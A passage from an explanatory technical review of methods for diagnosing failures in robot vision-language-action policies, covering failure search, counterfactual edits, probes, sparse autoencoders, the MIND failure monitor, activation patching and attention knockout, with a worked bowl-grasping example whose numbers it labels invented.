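so runs with the same outcome move together, and runs with different outcomes move apart until they are at least m from each other. A reinforcement learning agent then moves through this space. At each step, it finds the nearest labelled run, and it receives a reward if that run failed and a penalty if it succeeded. The reward is smaller when the nearest run is far away, and the agent loses points for repeating itself. Since the agent only looks up earlier results, the search needs no further robot runs.

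When shown one successful and one failed case, the trained agent identified the failure 76% to 84% of the time, depending on the task. Guessing would give 50%, and the best general vision-language model averaged 54%. On 21 changes that weren't in its training, the agent's accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks. On a physical arm, it correctly ranked four objects by how likely the policy was to fail with them, including a loaf of bread that was new to it. This is weak evidence, because the agent already had results for the other three objects and so had a one in four chance of placing the bread correctly by luck.

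Sagar and colleagues then used the results to improve a simulated policy for lifting a cube, whose accuracy was 67.9%. Further training on 1.3 GB of data from the failures that RoboMD ranked highest raised the accuracy to 92.8%, while training on 9.0 GB of other failure data raised it to only 85.5%. The paper describes this second set as "all failures" in one place and as randomly selected failures in another, so it isn't clear exactly what the comparison shows. The result does suggest that, at least for this task, a small set of well-chosen examples can improve a policy more than a much larger set.

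The agent's rewards all come from labelled runs, and people chose the changes for those runs from experience. The agent therefore cannot find a kind of failure that resembles none of those changes, such as one caused by a new floor polish. RoboMD also searches for changes that break a policy, whereas someone diagnosing a failure wants the smallest change that repairs it. One of its smaller experiments comes closer to finding such a change. In five runs with progressively weaker red light, a policy failed at the two strongest levels and succeeded at the other three. A few more runs between the second and third levels would have located the boundary more precisely.

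### When a change misleads

If an image model removes the reflection from the logged frame, the engineer should also use it to edit a patch of bare table of the same size and, as a second control, to regenerate the frame with no change requested. If the action chunk shifts as much in these controls as it does when the reflection is removed, the policy is probably responding to traces of the editing. Subtracting the original frame from the edited one also shows whether the model altered anything else.

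Physical changes can affect several things too. Changing the table's height, as Majumdar and colleagues did, changes both how the objects appear in the overhead camera's image and the height at which the arm has to stop. Success fell from 65% to 10%, which shows that the table's height matters but not which of these effects is responsible. Switching off a lamp removes a reflection and also darkens the whole scene. To separate such effects, the engineer needs another change that produces only one of them.

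A simulator is most useful when the suspected cause is something it models well. Software can reproduce an object's position exactly, but friction, deformation and reflections are much harder to reproduce. The cube experiment suggests that simulation can mislead even on a simple task. If a change works in the simulator, the engineer should repeat it on the robot before concluding that it identifies the cause.

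Sampling noise can make a useless change look effective. Watts and Cui reduced this problem by using the same random seeds for every phrasing. Yang and colleagues calculate that if two alternatives have equally variable results with correlation ρ, comparing them under shared conditions takes 1 − ρ times as many trials as comparing them under independent conditions. A correlation of 0.9 would cut 100 trials to 10.

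On a robot, the saving is usually smaller because the engineer can reuse the policy's noise but not the exact friction or small motor errors. Once the two runs produce different images, the same noise also leads to different actions. The engineer therefore still needs to repeat the runs in random order and use the tests described earlier for comparing failure counts.

### Two candidate changes for the bowl

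In the earlier example, the bowl robot failed in 14 of 20 runs with the lamp on and in 3 of 20 with it off. Suppose the engineer has a second idea: the bowl may be in an awkward place, and moving it 4 cm to the left might help. The engineer first makes this change in the frame from action 80 and recomputes the chunk with the logged noise. The gripper now closes at the rim, and the control edits leave it where it was. This justifies testing the idea on the robot, with the lamp on again. The table adds an invented result for this test:

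| Arrangement | Failures in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Lamp on, bowl in its original place | 14 |
| Lamp off, bowl in its original place | 3 |
| Lamp on, bowl 4 cm to the left | 4 |

Both improvements are unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values below 0.01 even after correction for two tests. Each change is a correct counterfactual explanation, as lowering the cube and centring it both were in the stacking example. The difference between three and four failures is too small to show that either change is better.

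Choosing a foil, meaning a successful run to compare with the failure, is more helpful than looking for the smallest change when deciding whether the lamp or the bowl's position explains the failure. Moving the bowl changes fewer pixels, but switching off the lamp takes less effort, so either could count as the smallest change. If the foil is a successful morning run with the bowl in the same place, the lamp explains the failure, whereas if it is yesterday's success under the same lamp, the bowl's position may explain it.

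The two explanations may also share one cause, because moving the bowl could shift the reflection away from the part of the rim that the policy uses. Testing both changes together in 20 runs would be a poor way to find out. The engineer would expect about one failure if the changes worked independently and perhaps three if they removed the same cause, and 20 runs are too few to distinguish these.

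A third change can test whether the reflection is the common cause. The engineer leaves the lamp on and the bowl in its original place, and covers the shiny part of the rim with matt tape of the same colour. If the failures drop to about three, the reflection is very likely the common cause, and the repair should include training images with reflections. If 13 runs still fail, removing the reflection is not enough. The lamp may matter because it changes the brightness of the whole image, and the new position may help because it is closer to where the bowl stood in the demonstrations.

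## Comparing the policy's internal activity in failed and successful runs

Suppose the tape on the rim stops the failures, so the engineer knows that the reflection caused them. The engineer still doesn't know what the reflection did inside the network. It may have made the network misjudge the distance and place the rim two centimetres too near, or it may have triggered the closing movement too early even though the network placed the rim correctly.

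The difference between failed and successful runs should show up in the policy's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for every token. A token can be a patch of the image, a piece of the instruction or a part of the action. Nobody can read these vectors directly, so researchers compare vectors from many runs and look for patterns associated with a particular fact or outcome.

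### Reading a known fact with a probe

The simplest tool is the linear probe. It multiplies the activation h by a list of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a probability with the logistic function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ( w · h + b )

Training the probe requires frames already labelled with the fact it should detect, such as "the rim is between the fingers" for the bowl. The engineer trains the probe on other runs and applies it to the activations from action 80. If the probe gives a high probability although the gripper is short of the rim, the network's estimate of the distance was probably wrong. If the probability is low, the gripper started closing even though the activations still represented the rim as out of reach.

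A probe can also score well by reading information that was already in the network's inputs. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained probes on π0.5 while it controlled a Franka arm. On held-out runs, the probes read facts about the arm, the hand and the objects with a median AUROC above 0.99. On a copy of π0.5 with untrained weights, the probes scored 0.51 in the action expert, about chance, but 0.87 in the backbone, the part that processes images and text. The untrained backbone still receives the camera image and the joint positions, and a probe can extract a lot from those alone, so a high score in the backbone doesn't prove that the network learned to compute the fact.

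### Subtracting the average success from the average failure

An engineer who doesn't know which fact to look for can compare the outcomes instead. The usual method averages the activations of the failed runs, averages those of the successful runs, and takes the difference:

v = (μ_fail − μ_success) / ‖μ_fail − μ_success‖

The score of a new activation is h · v, which is high when the activation lies towards the failures. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) compared this direction with a probe. They ran OpenVLA 100 times on five LIBERO tasks, and another 100 times with a black rectangle covering part of each image, which cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They then tested how well each method distinguished the steps shortly before a failure from the other steps of the failed runs. The difference of averages reached an AUROC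 of 0.654, and the probe reached 0.972.

The averages probably did worse because they cover whole runs, and most of a failed run is normal, whereas the probe learned from the steps just before the failure. The probe's score is inflated, though, because Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Its AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead of having a rectangle removed. Mahato and Ren also set an alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from runs with unaltered images, and those same runs still averaged 3.32 warnings each.

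*RoboIRS* (2026) reduces the mixing of normal and failing steps by labeling a failed run's steps as failing only once the hand leaves the region that successful runs pass through. It also computes a separate direction for each layer and token position, using at most ten successful and ten failed runs per task.

A policy's activations seem to follow the outcome of a run closely. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) altered activations during runs to push the policy towards success. Activations stayed near the average for ordinary successes throughout the runs that then succeeded, while in runs that still failed they shifted only partly or drifted back towards the average for failures. A run that is going well would look like a success anyway, so this alone doesn't show whether the activations or the good performance came first.

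Both methods yield an unlabeled direction, a vector of thousands of numbers. The engineer learns that the failed run differs from the successful ones along this direction, but not whether the difference concerns the rim, the timing or the lamp.

### Why single neurons mix concepts

Ahmed and colleagues compared individual neurons in OpenVLA with a list of concepts such as "the object is in the gripper", and no neuron in the layers they tested reliably matched any of them. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than a layer has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

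For example, a layer with only two numbers might represent "gripper closing" as (1, 0), "bowl near" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "bowl grasped" as (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, the pair of numbers identifies it. But the first number is −0.5 both when the bowl is near and when the robot has grasped it, so that number alone can't distinguish the two. The layer can represent more concepts than it has numbers because few are present at any moment, and a sparse autoencoder relies on this to separate them.

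### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, called a dictionary. Each direction uᵢ is a feature. The version that Ahmed and colleagues use first computes how strongly each feature is active:

f(x) = ReLU( W · x + b ),  αᵢ = γᵢ · fᵢ(x)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature can be completely off. The factor γᵢ is a learned scale. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = c + Σ αᵢ · uᵢ, where c is a constant vector, and training minimises

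L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ αᵢ

The first term is small when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The second is small when few features are active and their activations are weak. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Training uses no labels for concepts such as bowls or grippers. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active for any one vector. Other researchers drop the second term and keep only the k most active features.

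A sparse autoencoder's rebuilt activations always leave something out. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues measured how much this matters by running policies on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. π0.5 still succeeded at least 95% of the time. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to almost zero at three of the four layers tested and to 35% at the other, although the rebuilt activations captured at least 91% of the variance. OpenVLA chooses among discrete action bins, so a small error can shift the choice, and the robot often stalled. For OpenVLA in particular, the cause of a failure may lie in what the autoencoder discards.

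### From features to names

Ahmed and colleagues built MIND, a method that uses these features both to detect failures and to describe them. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active and writing down what they have in common. MIND replaces this judgement with a rule:

1. Train one dictionary on the vectors at all token positions, keeping them separate, so that a feature can respond to an image patch, a word or a part of the coming action.
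2. Fix a list of concepts in advance. State concepts describe the scene, such as "bowl grasped". Decision concepts describe the next action, such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, the simulator labels every frame with them. On the physical robot, the labels come from the arm's geometry, sensors in the hand and outlines of the objects in the camera images.
3. For each feature and concept, compute precision, the share of the feature's activations at which the concept is true, and recall, the share of the concept's occurrences at which the feature is on.
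4. Consider only concepts with a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05, and give the feature the one with the highest recall.
5. Check the name on runs that played no part in choosing it. The name holds if it meets the same limits there, in at least five runs, with no run supplying more than half of the activations.

Suppose a feature is on in 200 frames, and the gripper is about to close in 188 of them. The feature's precision is 0.94. If the gripper is about to close in 1,000 frames altogether, the feature's recall is 0.188. The feature gets the name "gripper closing next".

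Because the minimum recall for naming a feature is low, a feature named "bowl grasped" can be off in up to 95% of the frames in which the robot holds the bowl. When the feature is on, the robot is almost certainly holding the bowl, but the feature being off is only weak evidence that it isn't. Several features often share a name, which helps, but an explanation that relies on a concept being absent is still weaker than one that relies on a concept being present.

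### An alarm that splits into concepts

MIND turns the named features into a record of the run. For each feature, it stores whether the feature is on, the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was on, and how often it has recently switched on or off. All these numbers form a vector z, and a logistic model adds them up with learned weights:

s = w · z + w₀

Frames from successful runs are negative examples. In failed runs, only frames from the failure onset onward are positive examples. MIND sets the onset at the last time the robot drops the object or at the step by which 90% of successful runs had reached a stage the failed run never reaches, whichever is earlier. The alarm goes off when s stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

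Because the score is a plain sum, it splits exactly into parts. Let z̄ be the average of z over all frames of successful runs, and s̄ the score of that average frame. Then

s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ · (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

This is a contrastive explanation that compares the current frame (the fact) with an average successful frame (the foil). Each term measures how much one feature's departure from its usual activity raises the alarm score. A feature that is as active as usual contributes nothing, however large its weight. MIND adds up the terms of all features that share a name to get one contribution per concept.

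The example below applies this to the bowl at action 83, when the gripper closes, using invented numbers. For brevity, each concept has one number, the share of the last 16 frames in which it was on.

| Concept | Weight | Failed run | Average successful frame | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +1.20 |
| Gripper near bowl | −1.5 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.45 |
| Bowl grasped | −3 | 0 | 0.5 | +1.50 |
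| Arm moving down next | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 3.15. If an average successful frame scores −2.5, this frame scores 0.65, and the model's predicted probability of failure rises from 8% to 66%. The policy was about to close the gripper for most of the last 16 frames, but "gripper near bowl" was never on. This suggests that the gripper started closing too early. If the network had misjudged the distance, "gripper near bowl" would probably have been on by mistake.

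The largest contribution, however, comes from "bowl grasped", which shows little more than that the robot isn't holding the bowl. It appears because the foil averages over whole runs, including the time when a successful robot is carrying the bowl. At action 83, a successful robot isn't holding the bowl yet either. The engineer can get a more specific explanation by replacing z̄ with the average of successful runs at the moment their grippers close. If those values are 0.3, 0.6, 0 and 0.4, the contributions become 1.0 for "gripper closing next", 0.9 for "gripper near bowl" and 0 for the other two, leaving only the early closing and the missing approach. The split is still exact because the algebra works for any foil, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test this extension.

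The evidence behind a real alarm can be mixed. In an OpenVLA run with a black bowl, MIND raised an alarm at step 66, which was 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence and a forward movement for 13%. The largest part, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but had become inactive. MIND groups these features together without assigning them a concept.

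A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then writes a short diagnosis. It receives only text: the instruction, the intervals in which each concept was on, what a successful run would show by that step, the time of the alarm and the largest contributions. It doesn't receive the video, so it can't use the footage to fill gaps in the record.

### How well MIND detects and explains failures

Ahmed and colleagues tested in simulation whether the features they had named affect the policy's actions. They clamped a feature by fixing it at 1.5 times its recorded maximum throughout a run. In OpenVLA, clamping one feature moved the arm the way its name implied for 12 of 14 movement concepts. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, whereas clamping random features raised it by no more than 8 percentage points.

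Clamping a feature in π0.5 moved the arm along the expected axis but in the opposite direction. For example, clamping a feature that is active when the arm is about to move forward along one axis cut the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with directions from supervised probes, so it comes from how π0.5 encodes its actions, not from mislabeled features. An engineer can therefore tell from a feature's name what happens when the feature is active, but not which way the feature pushes the robot.

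MIND detects failures about as well as a monitor that uses the policy's full activations. The π0.5 test used 77 failed and 88 successful runs in simulation, on tasks where the researchers had moved and rotated objects to make the policy fail more often. MIND reached an AUROC of 0.991 and the full-activation monitor reached 0.988, a difference well within the margin of error. MIND caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 3% of the successful runs, compared with 95% and 6% for the full-activation monitor. On three groups of OpenVLA tasks, the basic version of MIND scored 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92, while the full-activation monitor scored 1.00, 0.91 and 0.92.

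The π0.5 score comes from a version of the monitor built on decision trees. Only the linear score can be split exactly into contributions, so the version with the best detection result does not give the cleanest explanation. On π0.5, MIND's alarm came a median of 10 steps after the failure onset, so it is not a forecast.

Detecting failures was much harder on the physical robot, where a fine-tuned π0.5 controlled a Franka arm with a six-joint hand. The robot failed in 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and in 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. The basic monitor reached an AUROC of 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups, and both margins of error include 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The best version of the monitor for the stove task scored 0.84. It caught 8 of the 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and gave one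 false alarm in 8 successful attempts. Ahmed and colleagues had fixed the candidate versions in advance but picked the best one after seeing the results, so 0.84 is probably too high.

The weaker performance on the robot was traced to the recordings. The operator stopped each failing run about two seconds after the failure began, so only 9% to 14% of its frames came after the onset, compared with about 65% in the OpenVLA simulations. The small number of runs was not the main problem, because the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00 when the OpenVLA data was cut to as few runs as the robot had. Where it is safe, letting a failing robot continue for longer would give a monitor more failure data to learn from.

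The written diagnoses were the weakest part. For OpenVLA, they named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases. A fixed rule applied to the same record got 16 right, so the language model did not improve accuracy. For π0.5 in simulation, the diagnoses were right for 33% of the detected failures and the rule for 36%. In the stove task, the diagnoses were right for 3 of the 8 failures that the researchers could score, and the rule for 4. The diagnoses were often wrong about whether the robot had never grasped the lid or had failed to place it, because features for holding the lid were briefly active in attempts where the hand was empty. In the cup task, the diagnoses were right for 4 of 10 failures but described only one or two of the 8 successful attempts as normal.

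In OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about the grasp, hold, placement and movement agreed with the record, so its inventions explain only a small part of the errors. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages that distinguish one type of failure from another. The missing and spurious activations probably contribute too. An engineer can use MIND's list of contributions to decide what to investigate, but should not treat its diagnosis as conclusive.

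### Are most features memorised?

The names MIND assigns remain accurate on new runs, which suggests that VLAs contain reusable concepts. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found that most features are memorised, meaning that they respond to one recorded episode, one scene or a narrow variant of a task. The difference matters for diagnosis because a feature for "gripper above the target" can explain a failure in a new kitchen, whereas a feature for one demonstration can at most show that the policy is replaying that demonstration.

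Swann and colleagues averaged all the token vectors at each moment and trained the autoencoders on the averages. They labelled 30 features by hand, half as general and half as memorised, and trained a classifier on four statistics: the share of episodes in which a feature activates, how many times it activates per episode, how strongly, and for how long. They then used the classifier to sort the remaining features.

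| Model and training data | Features in the layers tested | Memorised |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO | 7,175 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned on DROID | 6,649 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on LIBERO | 9,389 | 99.6% |

DROID contains recordings of physical robots in many buildings. The subset Swann and colleagues analysed covers 1,545 tasks, compared with 40 for LIBERO. The more varied data was associated with more general features. Some of these general features clearly influence the robot. One activates when the gripper is above the object it is about to grasp, and when Swann and colleagues added that feature's direction to the activations, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up.

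The classifier probably undercounts general features, as Swann and colleagues acknowledge. It is more likely to label a feature general if the feature activates several times per episode. One feature marks the arm's starting pose and appears in 73% of the LIBERO episodes, but it activates only once in each, so the classifier labels it memorised. Another activates when the robot grasps any kind of lid, but it gets the same label because few episodes involve lids.

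Ahmed and colleagues argue that averaging causes the high share of memorised features. Each moment in π0.5 has about 768 image tokens and a few dozen others, so the average is mostly image, and a concept that the network stores at one word or one action token can disappear in it. Swann and colleagues averaged because a moment is the natural unit for a robot, single image patches carry little meaning, and storing every token of one layer would take about 3.5 terabytes for their DROID episodes. They also ran a partial test that kept the words separate but still merged the patches of each camera image. The resulting features were harder to interpret, with fewer than ten general ones per layer. This is evidence against the objection, but the test left out the separate image patches and the action tokens that MIND relies on.

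The two studies also count different things. Swann and colleagues report what share of all features is general, while MIND reports how many features have a name that still holds under new conditions. In an OpenVLA dictionary, at most 59 of 16,384 features (0.4%) kept their name on new starting positions, close to the 0.4% that Swann and colleagues classify as general in OpenVLA. The remaining features could be memorised or could represent things missing from the list of concepts. MIND's test on an unseen task is also easier than it sounds. In two of the three groups of OpenVLA tasks, all ten tasks share a scene, so a feature could pass the test and still depend on that scene.

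Neither study ran the decisive experiment, which would be to train autoencoders on the same activations with and without averaging and apply both criteria to the results. Averaging probably hides some general features, but MIND's results are compatible with a dictionary in which most features are memorised. The question also affects *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which uses the same four statistics, with three others, to compare features across different kinds of robot model. For diagnosis, it is enough that some features are general and that an engineer can check which ones.

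### Features that go with failure

MIND starts from a list of concepts, so it can't find a warning sign that isn't on the list. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, start from the outcomes of runs instead. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on the ten long LIBERO tasks, and 51.6% of the runs succeeded. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the policy's first-layer activations. For each feature, they ranked the runs by its highest sustained activity and counted how many of the top 30 had failed.

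The top 30 runs for feature 480 came from four tasks, and 29 of them failed. In the videos, the feature's activation rises when the robot reaches a moka pot but then barely moves and doesn't lift it. Of the top 30 runs for feature 1578, 28 succeeded, and the feature is active while the robot carries an object to a basket.

Some of the other features may only identify a difficult task. Three of them also had 29 failures in their top 30 runs, but those runs all came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, at which OpenVLA fails 88% of the time. Thirty runs chosen at random from that task's 50 would include at least 29 failures about 3% of the time, so a search over 2,048 features could find such features by chance. Feature 480 is more convincing because it identifies failures across tasks.

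A vision-language model then described what happens in the video when a feature's activity rises. To test the descriptions, Rogers and colleagues gave them to a second model, which used them to predict how active the feature was in new clips. The descriptions scored an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other features. One description scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Rogers and colleagues regard the features as markers of an outcome and each description as a hypothesis.

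They also measured whether the features give a warning before the point of no return, which they located in 51 failed runs with four restarts from each saved moment and a limit of 10% success. Before that point, a predictor based on the features separated coming failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.65 for raw activations, with overlapping margins of error. The usefulness of the alarm depends heavily on the threshold for the predicted probability of failure:

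| Threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

An operator who tolerates few false alarms does not detect two thirds of the failures while they are still avoidable. The point of no return is also uncertain. With four recovery attempts per moment, one success is compatible with a true chance of recovery anywhere from 5% to 70%, and attempts that start late can fail because time runs out.

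A late alarm matters less for diagnosis than for prevention, because the engineer can study the recording afterwards. The point of no return is still useful for diagnosis, because activations after it mostly reflect a robot that is already stuck, so a feature such as 480 may reflect the result of the error. Rogers and colleagues therefore look for the interval in which a feature rises rather than where it peaks. They compare its median activity in the 15 steps after each moment with that in the 15 steps before, and keep the interval with the strongest lasting increase.

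### Features that change at an event

Labeling a whole run as a success or failure is coarse, because one label covers hundreds of steps. Jin and colleagues tie features to events within a run, such as reaching the bowl or releasing it. They find candidate moments from the path of the robot's hand alone, by choosing the fewest points that can be joined by straight lines while staying close to the real path. A typical run has four to seven of these points. Software then groups points from different runs of the same task that have similar camera images, robot states and progress through the run, and keeps the groups that appear in at least half of the runs.

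Each feature gets a score for how well its activity around these events matches one of three shapes: a brief peak, a step up or a step down. The score ignores the feature's average level, so a feature that is always on scores zero. The events come from the robot's movement and not from the activations, so they can't be chosen to suit a feature.

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and ran the policy again. In OpenVLA, switching off one of the five highest-ranked features lowered the success rate from 68% to 49% on average. Switching off a feature chosen for high average activity lowered it to about 64%, and switching off a random one had no effect. Ranking features by the timing of their activity therefore identified influential ones better than choosing them by average activity.

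The result did not carry over to π0.5. Switching off single features in its backbone changed the success rate by less than three percentage points. In the action expert, switching off almost any highly ranked feature reduced the success rate to nearly zero, regardless of the ranking method. Because so many features make the robot fail when switched off, the test can't show which of them matter for a grasp.

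Jin and colleagues also chose features from the events of one task and suppressed them on a different task. The success rate fell by similar amounts on the original and the other task, by 17.8 and 17.3 points for OpenVLA and by 24.0 and 26.9 points for π0.5. These features seem to be involved in movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping. This supports the view that the influential features are often general, even if most features in the dictionary are not.

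The method finds events only from the movement of the hand, so it records no event if the bowl slips while the arm continues on its path. A contact sensor or a record of the object's position would fill this gap, but Jin and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Searching the features of the bowl runs

The engineer already has 14 failed and 6 successful runs with the lamp on. The natural plan is to align them by their approach to the rim and look for features that are consistently higher in one group. The engineer could also align them by the kind of events that Jin and colleagues use.

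With so many features, some can separate the groups by chance. There are C(20, 6) = 38,760 ways to divide 20 runs into groups of 14 and 6. If a feature is unrelated to the outcome and has a different value in every run, it has a 2 in 38,760 chance of separating the groups perfectly, counting separation in either direction. Among 16,384 such features, about 0.85 would do so on average. The engineer could therefore easily find a feature that matches the outcome of all 20 runs but is unrelated to it. With only 50 named features, the expected number of accidental matches falls to 0.003.

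It is best to start with named features for the approach and the grasp, chosen before looking at the results. If the engineer does search the whole dictionary, they should test the candidates on a second set of runs not used in the search. A feature that passes this test may still be an effect of the gripper closing early rather than its cause. To find out, the engineer has to change the feature while the policy runs, or patch activations from a successful run into a failed one.

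## Testing whether an internal difference caused the failure

A feature that reliably separates the failed bowl runs from the successful ones may still not contribute to the error. The lamp's reflection brightens a patch of the image, so a feature that responds to bright patches will have a high activation whenever the lamp causes a failure, even if no later layer uses it. In that case, correcting the feature would not bring the gripper closer to the rim.

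An engineer can separate causes from symptoms by changing an activation while keeping the image, the instruction and the noise the same. The later layers then compute an action from the changed activation. If the action changes as the explanation predicts, the activation influences the action.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. It works best with two inputs that differ in a single respect, such as the same scene with and without tape on the rim, where one leads to a good action and the other to a failure. The engineer takes four steps:

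1. Run the policy on the successful input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the failed input with the same noise and note the action.
3. Run it on the failed input again, but replace the activations of some tokens in one layer with the stored ones. The later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how far the action has moved towards the successful one, then repeat the third step for other layers and tokens.

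If m is the quantity to explain, the result is

recovery = (m_failed − m_patched) / (m_failed − m_success)

If the gripper closes 2 cm short of the rim in the failed run, at the rim in the successful run, and 0.5 cm short after patching, the recovery is 75%.

The engineer can also copy activations from the failed run into the successful one to find which are enough to cause the error. Almost any disturbance can spoil a grasp, so this is weaker evidence than a repair, which very few disturbances would produce.

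The noise matters here too. If the engineer overwrites the last layers of a flow policy with activations from a recorded run, the network outputs that run's velocity a − z (action minus noise), whatever noise the new run started from. Starting from different noise z′ therefore gives

z′ + (a − z) = a + (z′ − z)

which is the recorded action plus an error equal to the difference between the two noise samples. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* confirmed this in simulation. Reusing the recorded noise reproduced the recorded action exactly, while two new noise samples gave errors of 2.18 and 3.73, although the action itself had a length of only 1.03.

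Patching needs one extra computation for every layer and group of tokens. A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

effect ≈ (h_success − h_failed) · ∇M

Here h is the activation and ∇M is the gradient of the chosen measure M in the failed run. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compared the estimates with exact patching and found a correlation of 0.95 for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. In four layers of π0.5, the estimate was close to zero although exact patching found a large effect. An engineer who works with π0.5 should therefore use exact patching, which requires computing 90 action chunks to cover the 18 layers of its action expert and five groups of tokens.

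### Injecting one task's activations into another

Patching can also cover a whole run. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, the researchers recorded π0.5's activations while it completed one task, A. They then gave it another task, B, with its own scene and instruction. At every decision, they replaced the activations of all 50 action tokens in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert with those from A. π0.5 normally completes about 90% of such tasks. With the injected activations, it completed task B in 2.6% of 1,968 runs, and in 99.6% of all runs its actions were closer in direction to A's recorded actions than to B's.

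A control shows that the content of the activations mattered. The researchers injected random vectors of the same length into the same layers in 200 runs. The actions resembled A's in 45.5% of them, which is about chance, although the random vectors also reduced success from 95% to 30% on one group of tasks and from 92% to 0% on another. The researchers also mixed A's activations with the policy's own in different proportions. At a quarter strength, 4 of 35 runs followed A, and at half strength, 34 did.

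The researchers repeated the test on a physical UR10e arm, with π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. When they injected activations from a block-stacking task, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 runs, although its instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they swapped the two tasks, the arm carried out the injected one in 18 of 26 runs and diverted in the others after failing to grasp the toy. The arm never switched tasks without injection, and it did so once in 48 runs with random vectors. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 runs the arm went to the old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up a different block.

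They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to places in the workspace rather than a concept such as "pick up the toy". The injection experiments are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The injection replaces layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (numbered from 0). The output then no longer depends on what the cameras show, and the arm replays a recording from a time when the object stood elsewhere. Even a policy that located every object perfectly would fail this test. When the researchers gave the arm the instruction for the original task and injected nothing, it reached for the object in its new place.

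Other results support the conclusion better because they involve no injection. In simulation, changing the object's name in the instruction had no detectable effect on where the hand ended up. On one long task, the policy failed from all 25 starting layouts in one block of consecutive random seeds, but succeeded from 23 and 20 of the 25 in the neighbouring blocks. When *LIBERO-PRO* moved the objects, success fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. These results show that the policy depends heavily on the layouts it has seen. They don't establish whether it memorises positions in the workspace or relative to other objects, as the researchers acknowledge.

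The figures for other models depend on the scoring method. For GR00T N1.5, 57% of runs followed the injected task when scored by the direction of the commanded actions, but only 7% did when scored by the movement of the hand.

The researchers also offer rules for diagnosis. If a robot goes confidently to the wrong place, they suspect the action expert, and if it never commits to a movement, they suspect the part that processes images and text. The rules come mainly from SmolVLA, a small model in which injecting activations into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the other part made it stall. These rules can only give hints. For example, the bowl robot closes its gripper confidently in the wrong place, which by these rules points to the action expert, but the error enters through the camera image.

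### Attention knockout

Patching changes the information in a token, while attention knockout changes which tokens can receive that information. In a transformer, each token uses attention to take a weighted average of information from the others. A knockout sets the weights between two groups of tokens to zero.

*VLA-Trace* used knockouts at two stages of the network. The first stage processes the images and the instruction together, and the knockout blocked information flow between them. The second stage generates the action, and the knockout blocked information flow to the action tokens from either the images or the text. The study ran π0.5 200 times on each group of LIBERO tasks, and the table gives the policy's success rates.

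| What the researchers blocked in π0.5 | Goal | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| Action tokens reading the images | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Action tokens reading the text | 96.5% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| Images and text reading each other | 11.5% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| Images and text reading each other, and action tokens reading the text | 10.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |

The Goal column is the most informative because its ten tasks share one scene, so the policy needs the instruction to tell them apart. Blocking the direct route from the text to the action did not hurt performance, but blocking the earlier exchange between images and text did. This suggests that in π0.5 the instruction first passes into the image tokens and reaches the action mainly through them.

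OpenVLA, by contrast, had 0% success on every group of tasks when the action tokens had no access to the text. When they had no access to the images, success was still 44% on the Spatial tasks and 16% on the Goal tasks. Blocking a single newline token, as a control, lowered OpenVLA's success by only 0.4 percentage points. An engineer could use such results to decide where to patch, choosing the image tokens for π0.5 and both the image and text tokens for OpenVLA.

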